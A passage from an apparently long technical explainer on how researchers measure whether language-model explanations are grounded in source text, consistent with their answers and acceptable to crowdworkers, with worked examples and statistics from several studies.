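When InstructGPT predicted first on the synthetic task, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent but only 51.6% were grounded. The gap can be this large because consistency depends only on whether the explanation supports the answer, not on whether the text supports the explanation. After writing "Tiffany", the model can produce a consistent explanation by adding whatever claim that answer needs, here that Nicholas is a governor, even if the text doesn't support it. The worked examples teach the model the form of an explanation, which a false sentence can fit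 as well as a true one.

On this task, all four models gave more grounded but less consistent explanations when they explained before answering. A model that hasn't yet chosen an answer is less likely to invent a fact to support one, but it may copy facts that answer a different question.

The figures also depend on the wording of the examples. Ye and Durrett reversed the two halves of each synthetic explanation ("Tiffany calls Nicholas and Nicholas is a governor"). When InstructGPT explained before answering, the reversal raised consistency from 64.8% to 97.6% but lowered groundedness from 72.8% to 53.6%. Each percentage therefore describes a model with a particular prompt rather than a fixed trait of the model.

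High consistency is a poor reason to trust an answer. On e-SNLI, 98.8% of InstructGPT's explanations entailed its label, but only 62% of the labels were right. Narang and colleagues had an earlier model, T5, explain its labels on MNLI, an NLI dataset for which it had no human explanations to learn from. In 82% of cases, most raters agreed that the explanation supported the label. Readers can spot an inconsistent explanation just by reading it, but they have to check the original text to spot an ungrounded one. Ye and Durrett warn that fluent but ungrounded explanations may deceive users into believing wrong answers.

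### How a flawed explanation gives away a wrong answer

Checking an explanation against the text can help a reader judge whether the answer is right. When InstructGPT predicted first on the synthetic task, 89.6% of cases had either a grounded explanation and a correct answer or an ungrounded explanation and a wrong answer. Combined with the table, this implies that 93% of its grounded explanations (120 of 129) accompanied correct answers, compared with 14% of its ungrounded ones (17 of 121).

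The task's design explains most of this. Only one person in each text fits the question, so an explanation that is both grounded and consistent must name the right one. Nearly all of these explanations were consistent, so a wrong answer almost always required a made-up fact.

The pattern is less clear on HotpotQA. When InstructGPT explained before answering, the same calculation gives 3 right answers out of 51 with ungrounded explanations (6%) and 152 out of 199 with grounded ones (76%). An ungrounded explanation was strong evidence that the answer was wrong, but a grounded one was only moderate evidence that it was right, because a model can report the text accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion, as it did with Atzerodt and Johnson.

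Ye and Durrett turned this into a procedure for the synthetic task:

1. Take InstructGPT's most probable answer and its explanation.
2. Split the explanation into its two statements and look for each one, word for word, in the text.
3. Accept the answer if both are there. Otherwise reject it and try the next most probable answer, up to the fifth.

The statement "Tiffany calls Nicholas" passes, but "Nicholas is a governor" fails, so the procedure rejects the answer "Tiffany". If the next candidate were "Matthew, because Richard is a governor and Matthew calls Richard", both statements would pass and the procedure would accept "Matthew", the right answer. The procedure raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8% without changing the model. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two smaller language models, stayed below 50% after training on 16 examples, the same number as in InstructGPT's prompt.

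The check doesn't test whether the explanation answers the question. "Megan, because Adam is a governor and Megan supervises Adam" would pass, although the question is who calls a governor. This mattered little because such explanations were rare when the model predicted before explaining. The check also depends on the artificial format, in which a true statement always appears word for word in the text. Ordinary explanations paraphrase the text, so requiring an exact match would reject most good ones.

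### Calibrating with word overlap

For the more realistic tasks, Ye and Durrett replaced the yes-or-no check with a score and trained a small model, called a calibrator, to adjust InstructGPT's probabilities. On e-SNLI, InstructGPT gives a probability to each of the three labels. Call this list *p*, and let *v* be the score of the explanation. The adjusted probabilities are

p̂ = softmax(*W*[*p*; *v*] + *b*)

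where [*p*; *v*] is the list of four numbers made by adding *v* to the end of *p*. *W* is a table of weights that turns those four numbers into a new score for each label, *b* adds a constant to each score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. With three labels, that makes only 15 numbers to learn. The training items need gold labels but no human explanations.

The calibrator can change the answer. Suppose InstructGPT gives entailment 0.50, neutral 0.45 and contradiction 0.05. Suppose also that training has set *W* and *b* to multiply each probability by 4, then add *v* to entailment's score and subtract 0.6 from it. If the explanation scores 0.9, entailment gets 2.3 and neutral 1.8, so the label stays. If it scores 0.2, entailment gets 1.6 and the label changes to neutral. (These weights are invented for illustration.)

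The score is the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the premise: *v* = |*E* ∩ *P*| / |*E*|, where *E* and *P* are the sets of words in the explanation and the premise. The next table compares a calibrator that uses this score with one that uses only the probabilities. Both start from InstructGPT's predictions, which were 59.4% accurate before calibration.

| Gold labels used | Probabilities only | Probabilities and overlap |
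|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| 64 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 96 | 65.4% | 67.6% |
| 128 | 65.4% | 68.5% |

With 128 labels, the full calibrator reached 68.5%, a gain of 9.1 points. Adjusting the probabilities alone gained 6.0 points, and the explanation's score added the other 3.1. With 32 labels, the score didn't help. The results varied by one to three points between sets of training examples, so the explanations probably make a real but modest contribution.

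On HotpotQA, the calibrator adjusts the model's confidence in its answer, so the model can decline the questions it is least sure of. Ye and Durrett measured accuracy averaged over every share of questions the model could answer. The average was 59.6 without explanations, 64.4 when InstructGPT explained first, and 68.8 when a calibrator trained on 64 labels also used the overlap score.

Word overlap is a weak check because it ignores what the words mean together. One HotpotQA question is about the nationality of the photographer Yelena Yemchuk. The text describes her as Ukrainian, but InstructGPT's explanation was "Yelena Yemchuk is Croatian photographer", with the nationality taken from a decoy. Four of those five words occur in the paragraph about her, so the statement scores 0.8 even though the nationality is wrong.

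The score has a different problem on e-SNLI, where an explanation can score high by repeating the premise without supporting a label. In the earlier pair about the sleeping man, the premise is that a man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. "A man cannot inspect a uniform while he is asleep" shares three of its nine different words with the premise and scores 0.33. "The man inspects the uniform in some Asian country" scores 1, yet it gives no reason for any label. Ye and Durrett acknowledge that groundedness hardly applies to e-SNLI explanations. They call overlap a weak signal and suggest replacing it with a strong NLI model. The calibrator may have picked up differences in wording instead of groundedness, for example if explanations of one label tend to repeat more of the premise than explanations of another.

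### Groundedness in recent models

Researchers now often make these measurements in fact-checking, where they can check explanations against the text of the evidence. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B 84 false health claims. Each claim cited a genuine study that didn't support it, and the models received the study's full text. The researchers kept only explanations with the right verdict ("incorrect") and divided them into separate arguments, one for each fallacy the model found in the claim.

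An argument that matched a human expert's was accepted without further checks. For each of the others, GPT-5 wrote questions about each part of the argument, and one of the researchers compared the answers in the argument with those in the study. The three language models then scored the grounded arguments for relevance and for whether they were sufficient to justify the verdict.

| Model | Arguments | Ungrounded | Grounded but inadequate | Accepted |
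|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 6.3% | 12.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 127 | 8.7% | 11.0% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 6.0% | 7.1% | 86.9% |

Between 6% and 9% of the explanations were ungrounded, a far lower rate than any for InstructGPT, and the texts were much longer and harder. The explanations failed to justify the verdict slightly more often than they misreported the study, while in 2022 the reverse was usually true. The comparison is loose because the tasks and definitions differ.

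The figures probably also overstate the quality of the explanations, because the study left out every explanation of a wrong verdict. With the same prompt and evidence, GPT-5 reached the right verdict 75% of the time, Qwen3-32B 73% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 45%. If recent models resemble InstructGPT, explanations of wrong verdicts are the most likely to be ungrounded.

The groundedness figures also depend heavily on one researcher's judgement. The first check confirmed 49.6% of Qwen3-32B's arguments as grounded. A second check by the same researcher, who knew which model had written the arguments, raised this to 81.1%. Ghafoor and colleagues explain that many of the automatic questions had been too generic, and they list the single annotator as a limitation.

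### Label support in recent models

Recent measurements of label support often use another model as the judge, much as Ye and Durrett suggested for groundedness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports a measure called label-explanation entailment, which Sun and three co-authors introduced in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). A language model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, chooses a verdict and explains how the evidence affects its certainty. A separate NLI model then judges whether the explanation, as the premise, entails a hypothesis that states the verdict, such as "The claim is supported by the evidence". The score is the share of explanations that the NLI model judges to do so.

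With an ordinary prompt, three open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters scored between 53% and 74% on two fact-checking datasets. The researchers found the pairs of passages in the claim and evidence that the model's attention connected most strongly, labelled each pair as agreeing or conflicting, and added the top three to the prompt. Scores rose to between 61% and 82%, and to between 68% and 85% when the researchers also reduced the model's attention to everything else.

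These scores are well below the 98.8% that Ye and Durrett found on e-SNLI, but that doesn't mean models have become worse at supporting their labels. The explanations in Sun's study describe reasons for doubt, including evidence against the verdict, so a good explanation may not entail the verdict. The NLI model can also make mistakes, particularly because its hypothesis refers to "the claim" without repeating it.

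Scores are much higher on a task where the explanation only has to justify the label. In *SMARTER* (2025), a study of toxic post detection, GPT-4o-mini judged that more than 96% of explanations entailed their labels on three test sets. Scores depend heavily on the task and judge, given that one study reports 53% and another more than 96%. A score near 100% is also of little help in spotting errors because, as on e-SNLI, explanations of wrong labels must be scoring high too.

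### Rejecting answers today

One way around this is to compare explanations for competing labels, since a wrong label may be harder to defend. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026), a model wrote one explanation of why a news claim was true and another of why it was false. GPT-4 generally rated the explanation for the correct side as sounder and more informative, though the ratings were closer for half-true claims. GPT-4's training data may have covered some of the claims, in which case its ratings would partly reflect that data.

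*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses a closer descendant of Ye and Durrett's rejection procedure. Two model calls propose findings for or against a claim, each with a quotation from the evidence. Ordinary code checks that the quotation appears in the cited passage. Another model call, the auditor, then judges what the quotation establishes without being told which side it was meant to support. The code admits a finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's, and derives the verdict from the admitted findings. If there are none, the system abstains.

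On 300 claims, six versions of this system issued between 149 and 168 verdicts each, of which 77% to 81% were correct. That is hardly better than the simplest alternative, a single call to Qwen 3.5 9B, which reached a definite verdict on 203 claims and was correct on 75% of them. Using the system's verdict where it gave one and the single call's answer where it abstained raised the number of correct answers from 186 to 195. But asking Qwen five times and taking the majority answer gave 196 at a similar cost.

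Checking groundedness added 22 points on the synthetic task but only about 3 here, probably because a genuine quotation proves much less about a real claim, where it can be accurate but irrelevant, ambiguous or too weak to decide the matter. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims, the single models and the audited system still reached verdicts on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of those passages may have been relevant, so these verdicts were not necessarily all mistakes. However, every verdict from the audited system had quotations that passed the check.

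The study scored verdicts but didn't test whether the admitted findings justified them. In an earlier run on 100 claims with retrieved web pages, the system corrected three of the single model's wrong verdicts. The researchers read the reasoning behind those three corrections and found it faulty in two.

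## How does an acceptability filter work, and how much does it add?

Checking an explanation against a source text helps little when the explanation rests on common sense, because the text doesn't contain the facts needed. Wiegreffe and colleagues used human judgements instead. They had GPT-3 write several explanations of each item, then picked one with an acceptability filter, a second model trained on crowdworkers' yes-or-no judgements.

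The researchers built the filter because GPT-3's greedy explanations often failed to satisfy everyone. All three workers accepted the greedy explanation for only 46.3% of CommonsenseQA items and 31.5% of SNLI items. The researchers aimed for unanimous acceptance because a system with many users needs explanations that almost anyone would accept.

### Five candidates, one choice

The method has five steps:

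1. Give GPT-3 the item, its gold label and some of the researchers' worked examples, and take the greedy explanation.
2. Sample four more explanations. Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability, so every run can produce a different sentence.
3. For the training items, show all five candidates to three crowdworkers, who each tick the ones they find acceptable.
4. Train a classifier to predict these verdicts from the item, the gold label and the explanation.
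5. For a new item, generate five candidates, score each one with the classifier and return the one with the highest score. This step needs no crowdworkers.

Workers had much the same instructions as in the head-to-head comparisons, but they also had to accept an explanation if any part of it was acceptable and sufficient, even if the rest was nonsensical or rambling. The filter therefore learned a fairly lenient standard.

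In symbols, let *x* be the item, *y\** its gold label and *e*₁ to *e*₅ the candidates. For training, an explanation has the target *a* = 1 if at least two of the three workers accepted it, and *a* = 0 otherwise. The filter outputs *s*(*x*, *y\**, *e*), its estimate of the probability that *a* = 1, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss

−[*a* · log *s* + (1 − *a*) · log(1 − *s*)].

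If the workers accepted an explanation, the filter's loss is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and about 1.61 for a score of 0.2. After training, the system returns the candidate with the largest *s*.

In testing, an explanation counted as acceptable only if all three workers had accepted it. For training, Wiegreffe and colleagues required only two acceptances, because this looser rule gave better results on the strict test in their early experiments. One likely reason is that unanimous acceptance was rare. Of the 4,500 SNLI explanations in the training set, all three workers accepted 702 and at least two accepted 1,323, so the looser rule nearly doubled the number of examples labeled acceptable.

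The training set for each task covered 900 items, with another 91 or 100 for validation and the same 250 test items as before. The researchers tried two classifiers, T5-Large and T0-3B, a larger relative with about 3 billion weights. T0-3B did better on CommonsenseQA, so they used it for everything else.

One CommonsenseQA question asks where there would be an auditorium with only a single person speaking, and the gold label is "university campus". Of the candidate explanations, GPT-3 assigned the highest probability to one stating that an auditorium is a large room for lectures and a single speaker is probably lecturing. This is true but doesn't mention a campus, and at least one worker rejected it. Another candidate stated that campuses often use their auditoriums for lectures and other events where one person might speak. For each candidate, the filter's input was the question, the answer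 and the explanation, followed by the words "Is this explanation good or bad?" The filter gave the highest score to the campus explanation, which all three workers had accepted.

### What the verdicts cost

Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that judging explanations is quicker and cheaper than writing them. It also makes quality easier to control. Unlike written explanations, three verdicts can be combined into one that is more reliable, and workers who rarely agree with the others are easy to spot.

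Workers took 35 to 39 seconds to judge an item's five candidates and earned 20 cents per item. Three workers judged each item, so wages for the training and validation judgments came to about $600 per task.

Judging isn't obviously cheaper than writing for a single item, though. Three workers' verdicts on an item's candidate explanations cost 60 cents, which would also pay for nearly two and a half minutes of writing at the study's target wage of $15 an hour, probably enough for a sentence. The saving comes from needing only about a thousand items, while e-SNLI's crowdworkers wrote explanations for a corpus of 570,000 pairs. The filter also depends on the 115 explanations that the researchers wrote for GPT-3's prompts, so it reduces human writing but doesn't eliminate it.

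### Why five tries beat one

A sampled explanation is usually worse than a greedy one because sampling sometimes picks unlikely words. But sampling five explanations gives GPT-3 five chances to produce an acceptable one.

| | CommonsenseQA, all three accept | CommonsenseQA, at least two accept | SNLI, all three accept | SNLI, at least two accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy explanation | 46.3% | 77.9% | 31.5% | 51.0% |
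| Single sampled explanation | 25.1% | 50.5% | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| At least one of the five | 79.5% | 97.7% | 51.2% | 79.5% |

Suppose that each candidate succeeded or failed independently of the others. On CommonsenseQA, the chance that at least one of the five would win unanimous acceptance would be

1 − (1 − 0.463) · (1 − 0.251)⁴ ≈ 83%.

The real figure of 79.5% is close to that. For SNLI, the same calculation gives 58%, and the real figure is 51.2%. Most of GPT-3's failures were therefore specific to one attempt, although it failed every attempt on some items, especially in SNLI. Repeated sampling would not help a model that failed on the same items every time.

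Luck also raises the results in the last row. Workers differ in how strict they are, so a mediocre explanation sometimes gets unanimous acceptance because all three workers who judged it happened to be lenient, which no filter could predict. This happens more often when there are five candidates.

### The filter against simpler choices

The next table shows the share of test items for which each method picked an explanation that all three workers had accepted. The last column uses ratings of the same SNLI candidates by new workers, who had judged none of the study's other explanations.

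| How the explanation was chosen | CommonsenseQA | SNLI | SNLI, new workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% | 13.6% |
| By GPT-3's own probability | 52.0% | 32.0% | 31.6% |
| By a filter trained on one verdict per explanation | 57.4% | 38.5% | 36.2% |
| By a filter trained on three verdicts per explanation | 59.9% | 38.7% | 35.0% |
| By a perfect selector | 82.0% | 52.4% | 46.4% |

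The perfect selector picks a unanimously accepted candidate whenever there is one. Its scores differ slightly from the 79.5% and 51.2% above because they cover only the 250 test items, while the earlier figures appear to also cover the training and validation items.

Choosing the explanation with the highest probability under GPT-3 is almost the same as using the greedy explanation, because a sampled explanation was more probable for only about 3% of items. This selection method is the right baseline for the filter because it gives what a user would get without human verdicts.

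On CommonsenseQA, the filter beat this baseline by 7.9 points and the perfect selector beat it by 30.0, so the filter closed about 26% of the gap. On SNLI, it closed about 33% (6.7 of 20.4 points). Out of 250 items for each dataset, that means about 20 more unanimously accepted explanations on CommonsenseQA and 17 more on SNLI. Greedy decoding, which requires nothing extra, had already gained 21 points over random choice on CommonsenseQA and 17 on SNLI.

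These gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained each filter five times and report variation of about one point between runs. This figure doesn't include sampling error, which is about three points with only 250 test items.

With the new workers, the filter's gain on SNLI fell to 3.4 points, or 23% of the gap. When two votes out of three were enough, however, the filter helped nearly as much with the new workers, raising the SNLI score from 50.4% to 59.2%, as with the original ones, where it rose from 51.2% to 60.3%. This suggests that the filter had not partly learned the first group's tastes. The smaller gain may be mostly noise, since one strict person can change a unanimous verdict.

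Paying for three verdicts per explanation instead of one also made little difference. A filter trained on one verdict, chosen at random from the three, was 2.5 points worse on CommonsenseQA and about as good on SNLI. Anyone repeating the method could collect around 5,000 verdicts for about $200 and get most of the benefit.

Some of the filter's recorded mistakes are debatable. In one question, a man removes a shelf to make room for especially tall hardcovers, and the answer is that the shelf was on a bookcase. GPT-3's most probable explanation was that bookcases full of hardcovers might need to be removed to make room for other things, which confuses the bookcase with the shelf. All three workers accepted it. The filter chose a different explanation, that tall books take up vertical space, so an upper shelf has to go. At least one worker rejected that explanation, so the choice counted as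 a mistake.

The filter has a larger advantage in sorting good explanations from bad ones across many items. Wiegreffe and colleagues ranked all 1,250 test explanations by score and measured average precision. For each acceptable explanation, this metric takes the share of explanations ranked at or above it that are acceptable, then averages those shares. A perfect ranking scores 100.

| Ranking | CommonsenseQA | SNLI | SNLI, new workers |
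|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-3's own probability | 45.6 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| Filter | 64.0 | 47.6 | 49.5 |

The filter scores 15 to 21 points higher here, and the gap doesn't shrink with new workers. GPT-3's probability is a decent guide to which of five explanations for an item is best, but a worse guide to whether any of them is good.

This makes the filter more useful to someone who can throw bad explanations away. The idea came from West and colleagues (2021), who used a similar filter while building a collection of commonsense facts and could discard whatever failed. But a system that explains its labels to users has to return an explanation for every item, even when all five candidates are poor.

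### More content, worse grammar

The filter picked an explanation other than the greedy one for 156 of the 250 CommonsenseQA items and 91 of the 250 SNLI items. Wiegreffe and colleagues had workers rate its choices on the same seven attributes as before. The table compares these ratings with those of the greedy explanations for the same items, using the same scales (for the amount of information, 0 is ideal).

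| Attribute | CommonsenseQA, greedy | CommonsenseQA, filtered | SNLI, greedy | SNLI, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Factual | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Grammatical | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| New information | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Label support | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Amount of information | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Acceptable | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

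The explanations selected by the filter improved most where GPT-3 had been weakest. On CommonsenseQA, workers found new information in about 85% of them, up from 55%, and support for the label improved greatly on both tasks. Grammar got worse on both, and the CommonsenseQA explanations were slightly but significantly less factual. These results are consistent with sampling the candidates, which produces more varied content and more mistakes, and with the instruction to accept an explanation if any part of it was good enough.

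In one SNLI example, the filter chose an explanation that supports the label more firmly but misstates the premise. The premise has an officer standing to the left of a large structure, the hypothesis is that an officer is enjoying coffee in a shop, and the label is contradiction. GPT-3's most probable explanation was that an officer in a black uniform is "not necessarily" one enjoying coffee, which would suit the label "neutral" better. The filter chose one stating that an officer "in a structure" and standing to one side is not the same as enjoying coffee in a shop. All three workers accepted it, although the premise puts the officer next to the structure, not in it.

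The table overstates the overall improvement because it omits every item where the filter kept the greedy explanation. Over all 250 items, mean acceptability would rise from 0.5 to about 0.7 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.0 to about 0.2 on SNLI. The human-written e-SNLI explanations scored 0.7, so the filter closed less than a third of the gap between GPT-3's explanations and human ones on SNLI.

The researchers then repeated the head-to-head comparison with the human-written explanations, using the filter's choices in place of the greedy explanations.

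| Human-written set | Preferred the human one | Tie | Preferred GPT-3, filtered | Preferred GPT-3, greedy | Alpha, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 2.9% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 78.9% | 0.25 |
| ECQA | 19.9% | 10.0% | 70.1% | 45.7% | 0.05 |
| e-SNLI | 49.9% | 6.9% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 0.14 |

With filtering, GPT-3's explanations went from a draw against ECQA's to a win by 50 points. The three workers barely agreed about individual items (alpha was 0.05), but the overall result still counts, because guessing would have split the votes about evenly. The low alpha suggests that the workers generally preferred GPT-3's kind of explanation, whatever the item. ECQA's explanations contain arguments against answer options that the workers couldn't see, which would produce that pattern, so this win is poor evidence that the filtered explanations were better.

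The filter made almost no difference in the comparison with e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest this is because the filter replaced the greedy explanation for only 36% of the SNLI items, and because nearly half the items had no unanimously accepted candidate.

### Using the filter on other models

Wiegreffe and colleagues released their trained filters along with GPT-3's explanations and the workers' judgements, so other researchers could use the filters without collecting new judgements. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) used the filters both to choose training examples and to score the explanations of models trained on those examples.

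They trained two open models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to give a label and then explain it. The training examples came from e-SNLI or from e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. They then tested the models on 19 other datasets: nine for NLI, six for fact-checking and four for detecting false statements in machine-written summaries. Most of these datasets have no human explanations for comparison, so a score that doesn't need them would be valuable.

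They scored explanations with a filter that had 11 billion weights and was trained on the SNLI verdicts. To test it, they collected human ratings of 1,560 explanations from 13 models on three of the datasets. Three workers judged whether each explanation justified the gold label, using Marasović and colleagues' four-step scale from "no" to "yes", scored here from 0 to 1. They compared these ratings with the filter's scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

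| Scorer | NLI (SICK) | Fact-checking (VitaminC) | Summaries (XSUM) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability filter | 0.466 | 0.469 | 0.475 | 0.484 |
| Themis | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.326 | 0.387 |
| Auto-J | −0.011 | 0.163 | 0.223 | 0.123 |

The filter beat Themis and Auto-J, two general-purpose language models trained to evaluate text. Its correlation was as high on summaries of long news articles as on short sentence pairs, which is impressive for a model trained on GPT-3's explanations of photo captions. But a correlation of 0.48 is only moderate, so the filter can still misjudge many individual explanations.

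The score is also unreliable for ranking models of similar quality. Workers gave two T5 models trained on e-SNLI almost identical average ratings, 0.679 and 0.678, but the filter scored the first 0.418 and the second 0.519. The filter did give its lowest score to the one clearly bad model, an OLMo trained on all of e-SNLI, which workers also rated lowest. Yang and colleagues warn that the filter may favour models trained on e-SNLI because its training data came from SNLI.

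The T5-Large filter first removed every explanation that scored below 0.3, and another method, FastVote-k, then picked a varied set of training examples from the rest. Workers rated explanations from five T5-Large models that help isolate the filter's effect. In each of two pairs, one model was trained with the filter and the other without it. The fifth model was trained on randomly chosen examples.

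| Training data | Selection | Human rating | Themis score | Filter score, 19 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, 64 examples per label | FastVote-k | 0.621 | 2.133 | 0.259 |
| e-SNLI, 64 examples per label | Filter, then FastVote-k | 0.679 | 2.367 | 0.281 |
| e-FEVER, 128 examples per label | FastVote-k | 0.589 | 1.867 | 0.201 |
| e-FEVER, 128 examples per label | Filter, then FastVote-k | 0.611 | 2.092 | 0.256 |
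| e-FEVER, 128 examples per label | Random | 0.623 | 1.983 | 0.206 |

Adding the filter to FastVote-k raised the average human rating both times, by 0.058 and 0.022. But on e-FEVER, workers rated the model trained on randomly chosen, unfiltered examples higher than the one trained on filtered examples. Each average covers only 120 explanations, so differences this small could be due to chance. The filter had little effect on how accurately the models chose labels.

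The automatic scores show a clearer benefit from filtering, but the filter score could be biased because the model that scores the explanations is a larger version of the one that selected the training data. Yang and colleagues checked this by selecting examples with a different scorer, Themis. The resulting OLMo model got a filter score of 0.303, compared with 0.307 for the model trained on filter-selected examples. This is some evidence against the bias, though it comes from one model. It also suggests that the acceptability filter has no special advantage over another reasonable scorer for selecting training data.

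The model with the highest filter score averaged 0.343 across the 19 datasets. Its average fell from 0.444 on NLI to 0.289 on fact-checking and 0.196 on summaries, where the source texts run to hundreds of words. Human raters ranked the three tasks in the same order, so the decline probably reflects worse explanations and not just a filter that is less reliable on unfamiliar tasks.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with more accurate labels tended to get higher filter scores, and concluded that these models explain better. Their scoring method partly guarantees this correlation. Each model explained the label it had chosen, but the filter scored the explanation against the gold label. When the model chose wrongly, even a good argument for its choice would look like a bad explanation of the right answer. The low score also could not warn users of the mistake, because calculating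 it requires already having the gold label.

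## What do people measure when they call an explanation acceptable?

The acceptability filter predicts crowdworkers' judgments of explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked the workers to tick the explanations that "adequately explain the answer". They gave the workers examples and a few rules, but mostly let them decide what counted as adequate.

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the workers' verdicts with workers' ratings of the same explanations for grammar, factuality and other qualities, which is one way to find out what the verdicts were based on. They did this for all five sets of explanations together: CoS-E, ECQA, e-SNLI and GPT-3's explanations for the two tasks.

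| Rating | Spearman correlation with acceptability | Ratings compared |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.31 | 3,750 |
| Generality | 0.25 | 3,750 |
| Label support | 0.22 | 2,943 |
| Factuality | 0.17 | 2,958 |
| Amount of information | 0.16 | 1,761 |
| New information | 0.05 | 3,750 |

All six correlations are statistically significant but weak. Even grammar accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the verdicts (0.31 squared). Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that no single attribute explains what people prefer, and that people respond to more than surface features. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because the two highest correlations are for grammar and generality, which they themselves class as surface features.

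### What a weak correlation can show

Noise in two sets of ratings hides some of the connection between them. Roughly,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(*R*₁ · *R*₂),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two ratings: the share of their variation that comes from the explanations and not from who happened to rate them. If both reliabilities are 0.3, two qualities that always go together will show a correlation of only 0.3. Alpha is a rough guide to reliability, and within single sets it was often 0.3 or lower. The verdicts also came from a separate run of the study, so the person who judged an explanation's grammar may not have been the one who accepted or rejected it.

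A low figure is therefore poor evidence that a quality doesn't matter to people. This is especially true of new information, because workers barely agreed on which explanations contained any.

Pooling the five sets can also distort the correlations. CoS-E's explanations are ungrammatical and workers rejected nearly all of them, which produces a correlation between grammar and acceptability even if workers ignored grammar when judging the other four sets. ECQA lowers the correlation between new information and acceptability, because its explanations contain the most new information but got middling verdicts. Across the five sets' average scores, grammar and acceptability correlate at about 0.8, and new information and acceptability at about 0.1. The correlations in the table may therefore depend heavily on how the sets differ, and be weaker evidence of why a worker accepts one GPT-3 explanation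 and rejects another. Correlations within each set would separate the two, but the paper doesn't report them.

Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) later got nearly the reverse order in *ACORN*. They had five workers rate each of 3,500 explanations on eight criteria, including an overall score of one to five stars. They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the stars from the other criteria. New information accounted for 58% of the predictive weight, factuality 20%, writing quality 7% and label support 2%.

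The wording of the question explains part of the difference. Brassard and colleagues asked how much new information an explanation gave to support the answer, with "none", "some", "sufficient" and "ample" as the choices. An explanation rated "sufficient" already supports the answer, so the separate label-support rating had little to add. They also used the majority view of five workers, which is less noisy than single ratings. Each worker rated all eight criteria at once, so a good or bad first impression could have influenced every rating.

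Some evidence suggests that impressions do spread in this way. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022), 75 crowdworkers judged fifteen question-answering systems, whose explanations were sentences taken from Wikipedia articles. Workers rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, whether it helped them understand how the system had reached the answer, and how usable the system was. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, put all three ratings in one group and ratings of the answer's correctness in another. Fifteen systems are few for such an analysis, but people may have one general feeling about an explanation and report it whichever question they are asked.

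### How far workers agree

Alpha for acceptability ranged from 0.04 on ECQA to 0.52 on GPT-3's SNLI explanations. The last column below is calculated from the other two and estimates how often two workers gave the same verdict on an explanation.

| Explanations | Votes to accept | Alpha | Two workers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 5% | 0.25 | 93% |
| e-SNLI | 85% | 0.15 | 78% |
| GPT-3, SNLI | 50% | 0.52 | 76% |
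| GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | 75% | 0.28 | 73% |
| ECQA | 55% | 0.04 | 52% |

Workers agreed most often about CoS-E, although its alpha is half that of GPT-3's SNLI explanations. When workers reject 95% of a set, two of them will nearly always agree by chance, and alpha corrects for that agreement. The alphas for CoS-E and e-SNLI are low partly because most explanations in each set were about equally bad or equally good.

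The same excuse doesn't apply to ECQA. Workers accepted about half of its explanations and agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance, so you learn almost nothing from a single verdict on an ECQA explanation. One likely cause is that the explanations argue against answer options workers couldn't see, which some workers may have tolerated and others not.

### Two votes or three

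Suppose three workers each accept 80% of explanations, independently of one another. All three will accept an explanation 51% of the time (0.8³), and at least two will accept it 90% of the time. With ten such workers, unanimous acceptance falls to 11%, even though the explanations and each worker's acceptance rate are the same. A unanimous acceptance rate therefore means little without the number of raters.

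GPT-3's greedy CommonsenseQA explanations can look mediocre or good depending on the voting threshold, since 46.3% passed when all three votes were required and 77.9% passed when two were enough.

Real workers' judgments are not independent, because some explanations are better than others. The next table shows how many of the three workers accepted each of the 4,500 explanations in the filter's training data for each task. The "by chance" columns show the results expected if workers accepted the same overall share, regardless of which explanation they were judging.

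| Workers who accepted | CommonsenseQA | By chance | SNLI | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 932 | 425 | 2,372 | 1,494 |
| One | 1,078 | 1,524 | 805 | 1,991 |
| Two | 1,194 | 1,824 | 621 | 885 |
| Three | 1,296 | 727 | 702 | 131 |

On SNLI, unanimous acceptance was more than five times as common as expected by chance, so the verdicts clearly measure something that workers share. But the workers disagreed on half of the CommonsenseQA explanations and about a third of the SNLI ones. Whether these count as acceptable depends on the threshold, and Wiegreffe and colleagues used a looser threshold to train the filter than to test it.

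### Judging the explanation without the question

Wiegreffe and colleagues also trained a version of the filter on the explanation alone. If workers judged whether an explanation fits its question and label, this version should predict their judgments poorly.

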